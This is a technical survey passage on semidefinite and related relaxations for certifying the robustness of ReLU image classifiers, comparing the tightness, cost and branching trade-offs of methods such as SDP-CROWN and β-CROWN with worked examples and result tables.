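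SDP-CROWN is therefore looser than the standard relaxation but tighter than ordinary bound propagation. It adds one parameter λ per layer, whereas a semidefinite relaxation needs about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. The optimiser adjusts λ together with the slopes α that α-CROWN already tunes. The proof that h is the best possible constant covers only a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero. In tests on three full networks, the average constant was also better than α-CROWN's.

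Chiu and colleagues tested 200 images per network. The first two networks below used MNIST and the other two CIFAR-10.

| Network, 2025 | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Product of layer stretch factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | 54% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 29% |
| Large convolutional, MNIST | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 77% |
| Medium convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 0% | 33% |
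| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

The last network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, and SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it. This network has more than three times as many neurons as the largest one Dathathri and colleagues tested, although they used boxes as input sets.

The final column shows how much of this success depends on training. It gives the results of a very simple method, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. Chiu and colleagues had trained all their networks to keep this product small, so even the simple method certified many images. On the large MNIST network, SDP-CROWN certified only 2.5 percentage points more. Its much larger advantage over α-CROWN is partly because a box approximates a ball badly in high dimensions. The results do not show how well SDP-CROWN would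 do on networks trained without regard to verification.

On the small network, the low-rank method certified 53% of images in about 18 minutes each. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image, but it leaves out the products of different neurons and so lost most of the low-rank method's advantage over the simple method.

### One program for all wrong classes

*Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, published in July 2026, reduces computation in a different way, by solving one program for all the wrong classes instead of one for each. It adds a variable βⱼ for each wrong class j, equal to 1 for the class with the largest margin and 0 for the others. The new objective is the sum of βⱼ times the score of class j, minus the score of the true class. Its maximum is the largest of the separate worst margins, so a negative upper bound certifies the image against every wrong class.

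The relaxation adds the βⱼ to the matrix for the last pair of hidden layers. It requires them to sum to 1, sets the lifted square of each βⱼ equal to βⱼ, and sets the product of any two different βⱼ to zero. Further cuts limit the products of βⱼ with scores and activations. Before solving, the verifier drops any wrong class whose highest possible score is no greater than the lowest possible score of another wrong class.

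Grouping the classes does not by itself tighten the bound. If the constraints on the neurons are the same, every relaxed solution for a single class is also feasible in the grouped problem, with that class's βⱼ set to 1, so the grouped bound is at least as high as the highest separate bound. The gain in tightness must come from using the computing time saved to include more products of bounds. Together with the triangle cuts, these products make the method's relaxation stronger than the standard one.

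The method also removes neurons that are always on, whereas earlier verifiers removed only those that are always off. An always-on neuron equals its weighted sum, so the verifier can substitute that sum wherever the neuron appears. But a neuron in the next layer then depends directly on neurons two layers back, and the chain of small matrices contains no products for such pairs. The method bounds the missing terms with additional constraints, which may loosen the relaxation somewhat.

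The program still grows with the number of classes. The cuts on products of a βⱼ with a score add four inequalities for every pair of classes. With 1,000 classes, that makes up to four million inequalities, unless the verifier can first rule out most of the classes.

### Two-by-two conditions instead of the whole matrix

In October 2026, Maleki and colleagues proposed replacing the condition P ⪰ 0 with conditions on small parts of the matrix. If P ⪰ 0, the lifted product of any two variables a and b satisfies P[ab]² ≤ P[a²]P[b²]. This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle with much less computation than a semidefinite condition on a large matrix. Maleki and colleagues impose it only for selected pairs of variables, and also require each lifted square to be at least the square of its variable.

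The method starts from the triangle relaxation and adds products in three groups:

- products of a neuron with one of its inputs,
- products of two neurons in the same layer, and
- products of two inputs to the layer.

For each selected product, the method adds a McCormick envelope, which consists of the four linear inequalities that follow from the bounds on the two factors. A neuron's ReLU equation normally involves its products with all its inputs. The method represents only the selected products exactly and replaces the rest with a single number that can lie anywhere in a known interval.

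The method chooses products according to the image and the wrong class. It ranks unstable neurons by the width of their input interval multiplied by an estimate of their influence on the margin. Unlike the order Lan and colleagues used for their cuts, this ranking accounts for ranges as well as weights.

In the two-neuron example, z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2. The triangle relaxation gives 3, the second-order cone relaxation gives 2√2 (about 2.83) even when it includes every product, and the standard SDP relaxation gives 2.41. The second-order cone relaxation improves on the triangle because of the ReLU equation. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the envelopes limit the lifted square of z₁ to 2, so z₁ cannot exceed √2. It is looser than the SDP relaxation because its two-by-two conditions, unlike P ⪰ 0, do not require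 all the products to be consistent with one another.

The method weakens the semidefinite condition but includes the triangle's chords, so it is not always looser than the standard relaxation. In the running example, it gives the exact maximum of 0.75, while the standard relaxation gives 0.875. Maleki and colleagues prove that the semidefinite bound is at least as tight as the method's bound only if it uses the same linear constraints.

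In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new relaxation certified more images than the linear one. On the fully connected MNIST benchmark, it was orders of magnitude faster than the semidefinite verifier. A second procedure, CORE, combines the methods. For each wrong class, it tries them in order of increasing computation and moves to the next class as soon as one gives a proof. If the last method fails for some class, CORE stops and leaves the image uncertified. On the same benchmark, versions of CORE certified the same share of images as the semidefinite verifier while reducing the average time by up to 86.3%.

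## Which missing constraints account for the gap

Researchers disagree about what the standard SDP relaxation lacks. Ma and Sojoudi attribute the gap to the dropped half of the rank-one condition, wwᵀ − M ⪰ 0, and argue that multiplying linear inequalities cannot help. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* attributes it to missing constraints on products. Fully enforcing either set of constraints makes the relaxation exact but is intractable, so the choice between them in practice depends on which approximation closes more of the gap.

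### An example that separates the two remedies

Let x lie between −1 and 1, with z₁ = max(x, 0) and z₂ = max(−x, 0). Then z₁ − z₂ = x for every x, so the true maximum of z₁ − z₂ − x is 0. The standard relaxation gives a maximum of 0.5, at x = 0, X = 1, z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0. The triangle relaxation also allows these activations, so the maximum stays at 0.5 when its chords are added.

Secant cuts bring X closer to x². Splitting the range of x at zero lowers the bound to 0.125, and splitting it into 20 equal pieces lowers it to 0.0125. The bound approaches 0 as the number of pieces grows, but doesn't reach it with any finite number.

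Products close the gap at once. With the two ReLU equations, one can check that

(z₁ − z₂ − x)² = −z₁z₂ − (z₁ − x)(z₂ + x).

Both products on the right are non-negative on every run. If the relaxation also requires their lifted versions to be non-negative, the lifted square on the left cannot be positive. P ⪰ 0 makes that lifted square at least (z₁ − z₂ − x)², so the objective must be 0. The solution may still have rank above one, because the average of the runs at x = −1 and x = 1 also gives an objective of 0.

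The missing constraint that accounts for the gap here is (z₁ − x)(z₂ + x) ≥ 0, which the relaxed solution violates with a value of −0.5. Lan and colleagues discarded constraints of this kind, and the relaxed solution satisfies all the cuts they kept.

Other examples suggest that the missing rank-one condition accounts for the gap. For the neuron max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) in the section on tighter cones, requiring every pairwise product to be non-negative left a gap of 0.073. Requiring the squared terms for both inputs to equal the inputs' actual squares would close it.

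### The redundant product

Ma and Sojoudi base their case against products of constraints on a proposition about a single cut. For a neuron with weighted sum s and activation z, they multiply z − s ≥ 0 by itself and show that the standard relaxation already implies the result. They prove this with Schur complements, but it also follows directly from the fact that the lifted square of any linear expression a·v is aᵀPa, which is non-negative whenever P ⪰ 0.

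Their wider claim that RLT cuts cannot reduce the gap depends on using only two linear inequalities per neuron, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, and multiplying them only within the same neuron. These products add no new constraints, because z² and (z − s)² are squares and z(z − s) is zero by the ReLU equation. They exclude products across different neurons because these terms do not appear in the original quadratic program. But the terms are entries of P, and the example above shows that constraining them can remove the whole gap.

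The count also leaves out the bounds. The box constraint is itself an RLT cut, obtained by multiplying x − l ≥ 0 by u − x ≥ 0. Without it, the standard relaxation of the running example has no finite maximum.

Even within one neuron, a product of two different inequalities can carry information. Lan and colleagues multiply z by its distance below the chord, u(s − l)/(u − l) − z, and state that for a single neuron the result follows from the ReLU equation. Substituting z² for sz turns the cut into

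−l(uz − z²)/(u − l) ≥ 0,

which for negative l means z² ≤ uz. That is the intermediate bound on the neuron's activation. The relaxation contains it only because someone supplied u and added the constraint.

### Removing one condition at a time

To find out which constraints matter, Brown and colleagues removed one group at a time from the doubly non-negative relaxation. They tested each version on their 100 random networks with ten hidden neurons and measured its error against the exact optimum.

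Each linear equation has one condition on its average and one on its average square. The tests removed these separately for the input limits and for the equations between layers. They always kept the ReLU condition and the requirement that the variables themselves be non-negative. A relative error of 100 means the bound missed the true value by 100 times its size.

| Condition removed | Relative error |
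|---|---|
| Input limits, average | Smallest of the five, sometimes exact |
| Input limits, average square | Typically of order 100 |
| Equations between layers, average | Typically of order 100 |
| Equations between layers, average square | 63 to 40,000 |
| Non-negative products | 243 to 51,000 |

In this formulation, removing non-negativity also removes the box constraint, because the only upper limit on the square of an input comes from the product of its two slack variables, which is the box constraint in another form. The squares of the inputs can then grow without limit, and so can any activation. This makes the errors in the last row less informative than they look, although Zhang and colleagues cite them as evidence that non-negativity is among the most critical constraints.

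The resulting problem has no finite maximum unless every hidden neuron's output weight lowers the objective, which would happen in about one random network in a thousand. The reported errors must therefore depend largely on where the numerical solver stopped.

The same applies to the average squares of the equations between layers. Without them, z⁺ − z⁻ = s only has to hold on average. A neuron with s = 0 could have z⁺ = 2,000 half the time and z⁻ = 2,000 the other half, giving an average activation of 1,000.

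The averaged input limits matter little because the squared ones almost imply them. For example, the limit x ≤ 0.1 is written as x + t = 0.1 with slack t. Without the averaged condition, the squared condition still sets the average of (x + t)² to 0.01, so the average of x + t is at most 0.1. Since the average of t is non-negative, the average of x is also at most 0.1.

These tests show that the doubly non-negative relaxation needs its product constraints. We cannot infer from them how much of the standard relaxation's gap comes from missing products, because the bounds here worsen when the box constraint is lost, and the standard relaxation keeps that constraint.

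### Comparing complete relaxations

On the same networks, the full doubly non-negative relaxation had a far smaller median error than LayerSDP, DeepSDP and the standard relaxation. Those three still had much smaller errors than those in the removal tests, and LayerSDP and DeepSDP were exact on some networks.

The paper's baseline is not the same relaxation as the standard one, although the paper calls the two forms equivalent. It describes the same network, using separate variables for the positive and negative parts of each neuron, but it omits a constraint. Raghunathan and colleagues' ReLU equation, Z = Y, ties the products of z directly to those of x. The baseline requires z⁺z⁻ to be zero on average and z⁺ − z⁻ to equal x on average, but it leaves out the condition on the average square.

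In the running example, this lets z come arbitrarily close to 3 even at x = −1. The bound on z − 0.75x rises from 0.875 to 3.75, while the true maximum is 0.75.

The paper does not say which version it solved. If it was the rewritten one, the comparison exaggerates the standard relaxation's gap. Zhang and colleagues describe their baseline as a relaxation of the same split form, so their comparison may have the same problem.

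One change in the paper's rewriting of DeepSDP goes in the other direction. DeepSDP requires the sum of two products, zⱼ(z_k − s_k) + z_k(zⱼ − sⱼ), to be non-negative, while the paper requires each product to be non-negative separately. Both products are always non-negative when the network actually runs, but the separate conditions are stronger in a relaxation.

The doubly non-negative relaxation is often exact, and that result does not depend on any of this because exactness is judged against the mixed-integer optimum, an independent benchmark. Pairwise products together with P ⪰ 0 are therefore enough to close most of the gap on small, untrained networks, without a constraint that forces the rank down.

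### What intermediate bounds contribute

The best evidence from a trained network concerns the simplest product, the intermediate bound z(u − z) ≥ 0. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out these bounds in a 2018 test, more than 90% of examples went uncertified. They do not name the network, but it was almost certainly the one with three hidden layers, because their other two have a single hidden layer, and for those the relaxation uses bounds only on the inputs. With the intermediate bounds, 18% of examples went uncertified on the three-layer network.

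A small example shows the effect of an intermediate bound. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let z = max(x, 0), and add a redundant neuron y = max(z, 0), so that y − z is always 0. Without an intermediate bound, the relaxation allows z = 0 with Z = 1. The second neuron's activation can reach (z + √Z)/2, so y can be 0.5 when z = 0, and the bound on y − z is 0.5. Adding Z ≤ z, the intermediate bound for u = 1, forces Z to be 0 whenever z is 0 and lowers the bound on y − z to 0.125.

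One product per neuron can thus have a large effect without restoring the rank-one condition. But the 2018 result is a count of certificates and doesn't include the gaps. Improving the bound by 0.1 can change that count greatly if many margins lie just below zero, but may not change it otherwise. The smaller losses that Ueda and colleagues found on narrow networks suggest that the effect also varies between networks.

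### Certificates, exact bounds and worst-case inputs

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three goals as one.

A certificate needs only an upper bound below zero. In one test, Ma and Sojoudi's own cuts gave such a bound for every Iris input, although the large trace gaps show that the matrices were far from rank one.

The bound is exact as long as at least one optimal solution has rank one, which is what Azuma and colleagues mean by "tight." The solver does not have to return that solution, because every optimal solution gives the same bound.

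In practice, rank matters for recovering a worst-case input, because the first row of a higher-rank matrix may be a harmless average of several worst-case inputs.

Even then, recovery is sometimes possible. In Brown and colleagues' rank-four example, the network computes |x₁| + |x₂|, up to sign, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2, at the four corners of the square, and the relaxation gives 2.0002. The first row of their solution corresponds to an input of about (−0.12, −0.09), where the value is 0.21.

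They then searched numerically for a factorisation P = VVᵀ with no negative entries in V, and found one in which V had four columns. Dividing each column by its entry for the constant 1 gave the four corners. The factorisation reproduced every entry of P to within about 0.0001. The method can fail, because a doubly non-negative matrix may have no such factorisation. Even so, finding attacks does not strictly require a rank-one solution, though having one is convenient.

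### The missing experiment

None of the tests above measures how much of the gap each family of constraints closes. Brown and colleagues changed the formulation along with the constraints, and their comparison did not include Ma and Sojoudi's cuts. The Iris experiment included no products and no exact optimum. Lan and colleagues came closest. They added products to LayerSDP, kept the same intermediate bounds, and certified more images, but they too counted certificates and did not measure the remaining gap.

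A decisive experiment would start from the standard relaxation in its original form, with one fixed set of intermediate bounds. It would then add each family separately:

- the triangle's chords,
- products of neurons with bounds on their inputs,
- products of different neurons in the same layer, including (zⱼ − sⱼ)(z_k − s_k) ≥ 0, and
- disjunctive cuts from secants.

The test should also remove each family of constraints from the full combination, because the families overlap. In the running example, the product of x − l and z − x helps to imply the chord, so a test that only adds constraints would count the same improvement for both.

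The networks should include trained ones with several hidden layers, small enough for a mixed-integer solver to find the true worst margin. Zhang's 2020 network for 7-by-7 digit images, with three layers of 50 neurons, is a plausible candidate. The gap should be reported in units of the margin, because relative errors become huge when the true optimum is close to zero, and because a certificate depends on whether the gap is smaller than the worst margin's distance from zero.

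If the gap stayed large with every pairwise product included, the next options would be to split the problem or add products of three and four variables. Azuma and colleagues have proved that adding such products is sufficient for a narrow class of one-layer networks.

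## What tightening costs, and whether branching buys more

A verifier can use its computing time to tighten the relaxation or to split the problem into cases, and researchers disagree about which gives more certificates. Semidefinite methods compute a few tight bounds, while branching verifiers such as α,β-CROWN compute many looser ones by bound propagation and split again wherever a bound is inconclusive. Each split can double the number of cases, so a tighter bound that settles every case ten splits earlier can replace about 1,000 looser ones. It then saves time only if it takes less than about 1,000 times as long to compute as a looser bound.

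### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, because such a network can encode Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The network has an input xᵢ between −1 and 1 for each point i. For each edge between i and j, it has two neurons, max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0) and max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0), which add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The objective is the sum of all the neurons. It is a convex function of the inputs, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every input is −1 or 1 and the signs divide the points into two groups. There, each edge between the groups contributes 2 and every other edge contributes 0, so the maximum is twice the size of the largest cut.

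This maximum is always even, so any upper bound less than 2 above it is enough to determine it. A polynomial-time method that guaranteed a gap below 2 on every network would therefore solve Max-Cut in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Exact verification is NP-hard, so any method that guarantees a zero gap must become intractable on some networks. Secant cuts can require too many dividing points and rounds, sum-of-squares relaxations can require matrices that are too large, and branch and bound can require too many cases. The completely positive program is hard to solve because of its cone constraint. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not settle which approach needs the least work on trained networks.

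### Fewer cases or faster bounds

For a graph with three points, each joined to the other two, the objective is |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|. The true maximum is 4, because two of the three points always end up in the same group. The triangle relaxation gives 6, because its chords allow all three terms to be 2 at once. The standard SDP relaxation replaces each term with the distance between two vectors of length at most 1. The sum of these distances is largest when the vectors are 120 degrees apart, where it equals 3√3, or about 5.20.

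A verifier can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, then on the sign of x₂ − x₃ and, if necessary, on the sign of x₁ − x₃. Each split makes one term linear. After two splits, the triangle bound is 4 in two of the four cases and 6 in the others, while the semidefinite bound is 4 or about 4.83. How many bounds the verifier has to compute depends on what it has to prove.

| To prove that the objective is below | Triangle bounds | Semidefinite bounds |
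|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 7 |
| 4.5 | 11 | 11 |

At a threshold of 5.5, the semidefinite method is faster overall if each of its bounds takes less than 11 times as long to compute as the looser bound. At a threshold of 4.5, it saves no splits. A tight relaxation helps most when the worst margin is well below zero but the looser bound is not.

### Memory and time of an interior-point solver

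At each step, an interior-point solver solves a system with one equation per constraint. With m constraints, the system's matrix has m rows and is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, which takes about 4m² bytes at eight bytes per number. The standard relaxation has about four linear constraints per neuron, so N neurons need about 64N² bytes. Adding one cut for each pair of neurons raises m to about N²/2 and the memory to about N⁴ bytes.

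Lan and colleagues give the time for one step as n³m + n²m² + m³, where n is the number of rows of P. If we ignore the inputs, n is about N. One step then takes about 20N⁴ operations for the standard relaxation and about 0.4N⁶ with the cuts.

| Neurons | Memory, standard | Operations per step, standard | Memory, one cut per pair | Operations per step, one cut per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 MB | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.1 GB | 4 × 10¹¹ |
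| 1,000 | 64 MB | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 TB | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 6.4 GB | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10 PB | 4 × 10²³ |

At a trillion operations per second, one solver step on the standard relaxation takes about 20 seconds for 1,000 neurons and more than two days for 10,000. A solver usually needs a few dozen steps. Adding a cut for every pair raises the time per step for 1,000 neurons to more than four days.

These figures assume that the solver ignores the many zeros in the constraints. A solver that exploits them can avoid most of the first two terms in the formula, leaving roughly cubic growth for the standard relaxation. Even without any cuts, a solver that keeps a separate unknown for every entry of P does worse, and its memory use matches the 10 petabytes that Dathathri and colleagues quoted for 10,000 activations.

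Measured times vary just as widely. In 2018 the standard relaxation took about 25 minutes per image, and typical times in 2020 were 5 to 20 minutes per instance. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 35 minutes per wrong class and 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor, for networks with 500 hidden neurons. But in 2021 Batten and colleagues needed only 12 seconds for a network of the same size, after removing inactive neurons and rewriting the problem for the solver. The formulation can thus change the time by a factor of more than 1,000, so a single published timing is weak evidence of how much time the relaxation itself requires.

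### When the solver fails

More time does not help if the solver fails. Interior-point solvers rely on strict feasibility, which means there must be a feasible matrix P whose eigenvalues are all positive. Ueda and colleagues call the loss of this property in deep networks interior-point vanishing. They measured it by maximizing the smallest eigenvalue of P over all feasible matrices.

The networks had 20 neurons per layer and took images of 5 by 5 pixels. For MNIST, the best smallest eigenvalue averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. From ten layers on, it was zero to within numerical error. Even with 512-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than usual, the solver finished only 18% of the ten-layer problems and none of the 16-layer ones.

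An upper bound of zero on a neuron rules out strict feasibility, but Ueda and colleagues delete every neuron with a computed bound of zero before solving. Neurons with small positive bounds remain, and they cause nearly the same problem. If an activation lies between 0 and u, the constraint Z ≤ uz and the condition Z ≥ z² together give Z ≤ u². The smallest eigenvalue of P is at least zero and at most the smallest diagonal entry, so a single neuron with u = 10⁻⁴ limits it to at most 10⁻⁸. A deeper network has more chances to contain such a neuron.

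Because the feasible matrices are bounded, the relaxation and its dual still have the same optimal value in theory. But the dual may have no optimal multipliers, and a solver whose multipliers keep growing runs out of precision. As long as the verifier computes its bound from valid multipliers, a solver failure leaves the input uncertified but does not produce a false certificate.

Ueda and colleagues tested five remedies on full-size MNIST images, with ordinary precision and 50 problems per depth. The table shows how often the solver succeeded with the two existing relaxations and the two best remedies.

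| Layers | Standard SDP relaxation | LayerSDP | ReLU equation loosened by 0.01 | Intermediate bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The other three remedies were rescaling the matrix, rescaling the weights and replacing the ReLU with a slightly sloped version. None solved more than 8% of the ten-layer problems. Loosening the ReLU equation made the bounds noticeably worse, so removing the intermediate bounds was the best option on these narrow networks.

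The reason it worked is less clear. In the high-precision measurements, removing the intermediate bounds left the best smallest eigenvalue at about 10⁻⁹ with ten layers and at zero, within numerical error, with twelve. Yet the solver succeeded on every twelve-layer problem in the later test, so the lack of an interior cannot be the only cause of the failures.

Ueda and colleagues also found smallest eigenvalues near zero in four networks from earlier research, with up to nine layers of 100 neurons. They solved one problem per network, in ordinary precision, which may not distinguish a very thin interior from an empty one. They expect first-order solvers to have even more difficulty but did not test any.

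Facial reduction, a known remedy, rewrites the problem in a smaller space where an interior exists. It requires solving further semidefinite programs, which can have numerical problems of their own, so Ueda and colleagues left it for future work.

### The case for branching

Bound propagation avoids these solvers, but it is limited by the single-neuron barrier. A method that relaxes each neuron separately cannot be tighter than the triangle relaxation, so the best bound it can give in the three-point graph is 6. Splitting overcomes this barrier because a split neuron is linear in each case. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, each case is an ordinary linear program.

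β-CROWN, the branching part of α,β-CROWN, avoids solving that program from scratch. Suppose a case requires s ≥ 0 for some neuron's weighted sum s. The verifier adds βs to the objective, with β ≥ 0. This cannot lower the objective on any run in the case, so the result remains a valid upper bound. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the bound on x₂ − x₁ is 2. In the case x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, adding x₁ − x₂ with β = 1 reduces the bound to 0. The added term is linear, so it passes backwards through the layers like any other, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

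BICCOS, a 2024 successor, also learns cuts from finished cases. If the verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists with two particular neurons both on, it can rule out that combination everywhere else in the search. Such a cut excludes true runs of the network, but only ones the verifier has already proved safe.

Branching works best when few neurons are unstable. As the allowed perturbation grows, more neurons become unstable, the chords get looser, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Chiu and colleagues found in 2025 that, on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and a ball of allowed inputs, branching raised the share of certified images from 2.5% to only 5%. BICCOS reached 6%, and the slowest of these methods took 289 seconds per image.

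### Branching on a semidefinite relaxation

The two approaches can be combined. In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023), Lan and colleagues start from LayerSDP and add one secant cut per neuron. Unlike Ma and Sojoudi, they don't need to compute eigenvectors of the current solution, because the direction of each cut follows from the ReLU equation.

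To find this direction, think of P as describing a random vector again. For a neuron with average weighted sum s and average activation z, the relaxed ReLU equation reads

z(z − s) + (variance of z − covariance of s and z) = 0.

The inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s make the first term non-negative, so the averages can violate the ReLU constraint only if the bracket is negative. The bracket is a quadratic form with only one negative eigenvalue, (1 − √(1 + ‖w‖²))/2, where w contains the neuron's incoming weights. If the vector has no variance along the corresponding eigenvector, the bracket cannot be negative, so z(z − s) must be zero and the averages satisfy the ReLU constraint.

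Lan and colleagues prove that imposing this condition for every neuron makes the relaxation exact. The first row of P is then a true run of the network, even if P has rank above one. The condition is not convex, so they replace it with a secant cut.

In the running example, where x lies between −1 and 3, the direction is approximately x + 0.41z, which ranges from −1 to 4.24. At the relaxed solution, the lifted square of this quantity is 6.5. The secant over the whole range allows up to 7.5, so it does not exclude the solution. Splitting the range in half does exclude it, because the limit in the lower half falls to about 2.3 and the solution also violates the secant in the upper half.

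With branching, the bounds can in principle converge to the true worst margin. Splitting a ReLU at zero removes that neuron's error completely, while dividing a range into shorter ones only reduces it.

Lan and colleagues report that their method certified more inputs than the baselines they tested. The main obstacle is the time each case takes. At LayerSDP's 2023 speed, 100 cases on a network with five layers of 100 neurons would take about 39 hours.

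### Running cheap verifiers first

A cascade reduces the number of semidefinite programs to solve and needs no branching. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues run a linear verifier on every image and pass only the uncertified ones to the standard SDP relaxation. A certificate from either method is valid, so the cascade certifies every image that either can certify.

The tests used the two 500-neuron MNIST networks from 2018 with ε = 0.1. On the network trained for the gradient bound, the linear method certified 42% of images and the cascade 88%, and the attack showed that no method could certify more than 90%. On the network trained for the linear bound, the linear method certified 82% and the cascade 88%, which was the limit. The semidefinite relaxation alone also certified 88% on both networks, so here the cascade saved time but certified no more images.

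The reported times fell from 329 minutes per image to 191 on the first network and 59 on the second. To the nearest minute, these figures equal 329 multiplied by the share of images that the linear method left over, 58% and 18%. They therefore appear to be estimates that assume the remaining images take average time and the linear method takes none.

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues save more time by solving looser versions of the semidefinite program before the full one. A version with fewer constraints also certified 88% on the first network, in 152 minutes instead of 329. They report that this brings the total time savings to 66% and 89.5%. Their lowest time, about 35 minutes per image, is still far above the 12 seconds Batten and colleagues needed, so a better formulation might save more time than the cascade does.

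In another MNIST example, the linear method certified 14% of images, the semidefinite method 22%, and the cascade 36%. The cascade's figure is the sum of the other two, so the two methods had no certified image in common. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge. A cascade is useful then because one solver's failure does not affect the others.

### Keeping the tilted shape of a ball

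In 2026, Chiu and colleagues extended SDP-CROWN to networks that weren't trained to keep their layers from stretching their inputs. A weight matrix turns a ball of inputs into an ellipsoid, usually tilted relative to the coordinate axes. The original SDP-CROWN encloses this in an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which can be much larger.

For example, let (x₁, x₂) lie in a disc of radius 1, and let s₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂. The difference s₁ − s₂ is 0.2x₂, so it never exceeds 0.2. SDP-CROWN's enclosure is a disc of radius √2, which allows a difference of 2. The new method keeps the ball constraint on the inputs and the equations that express s₁ and s₂ in terms of them, so it represents the set of possible first-layer weighted sums exactly. The paper calls this set an affine image.

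Using this set in a semidefinite relaxation requires an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from WᵀW, with different weights on the neurons. Enforcing the exact condition would mean solving a large semidefinite program. Chiu and colleagues instead bound the eigenvalue by the largest row sum, taking absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. They also optimise a rescaling of the rows and columns to reduce these sums.

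Row sums suit convolutional layers, where each input interacts with only a few others. With a 4-by-4 filter, a pixel interacts with at most 48 other pixel positions. In a fully connected layer, every pair of inputs can interact. For 784 inputs and 100 neurons with random ±1 weights, the absolute values in each row of WᵀW sum to about 6,300, while the largest eigenvalue is about 1,400.

The method also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds, which the original SDP-CROWN takes from α-CROWN. It can replace the bound computation inside β-CROWN's branching. To save time, it computes the multipliers for the affine image once and keeps them fixed in all later cases.

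The experiments test both the low-compute bound and the tight bound with and without branching, so tightening and branching can be compared directly. All five networks in the table have two convolutional layers and about 5,000 to 6,000 hidden neurons, and none was trained to limit how much its layers stretch their inputs. The allowed inputs form a ball. The computer had a 32-core processor and four RTX 4090 graphics cards, and the branching methods had 150 seconds per image.

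| Network and radius, 2026 | Attack limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN (with branching) | Affine image | Affine image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training, 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 29.5% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 24% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, first adversarially trained, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 39.5% | 49% |
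| CIFAR-10, second adversarially trained, 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

Starting from α-CROWN, branching added 2.5 to 26.5 percentage points, while the tighter bound added 37 to 90.5. The tighter bound took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 105 to 147 for β-CROWN. Branching after tightening added another 4.5 to 17.5 points. BICCOS certified only one point more than β-CROWN on each network. Huan Zhang worked on all of these methods, which makes it less likely that the competing methods did worse because they were poorly tuned.

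These results do not cover fully connected networks of the same kind. On the five networks in the table, the method applied the affine image only to the first layer, which was always convolutional. On networks trained to limit stretching, it used the older ball constraint, which is already nearly tight there, so its gains of 2 to 11.5 points over SDP-CROWN on these networks without branching must come from the better slopes. On the network with about 65,000 neurons, it certified 66.5% of images without branching, taking 8 seconds per image. Branching raised this to 70.5%, and no method could certify more than 72.5% on that network.

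In 2025 the low-rank semidefinite method certified 53% of images on the small fully connected network, but the 2026 paper gives an attack limit of 50.5% for the same network and radius. Both papers report identical results for SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN and the simple stretch-factor method, which suggests that they used the same images. If so, a few of the 2025 certificates must be wrong, perhaps because of numerical errors.

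### Boxes and balls

The advantage of semidefinite bounds depends strongly on the shape of the input set. Bound propagation is close to the best possible method that treats neurons separately when the inputs form a box. But it has to enclose a ball of inputs in a much larger box, and branching has to make up for this loss in every case.

In tests on boxes, branching has either beaten semidefinite methods or roughly matched them. On the MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN beat the iterative semidefinite scheme by 22 points in 2023. It roughly matched the version with products of bounds, though that version may have been tested at a smaller ε, which would have made verification easier. α,β-CROWN did at least as well as Chiu and Zhang's low-rank method, in much less time. The affine-image method works for boxes in theory, but the published tests use only balls.

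Chiu and colleagues noted in 2025 that many of the highest-ranked verifiers in VNN-COMP, the field's main competition, rely on bound propagation. Ueda and colleagues observed that leading verifiers rarely use semidefinite relaxations, and suggested interior-point vanishing as a reason, along with computing time.

For balls, full semidefinite relaxations remain a good choice on small networks. Above about 10,000 neurons they become impractical, and the strongest results come from using semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation, preferably with branching. Semidefinite relaxations also remain useful for quadratic properties, such as a limit on squared error.
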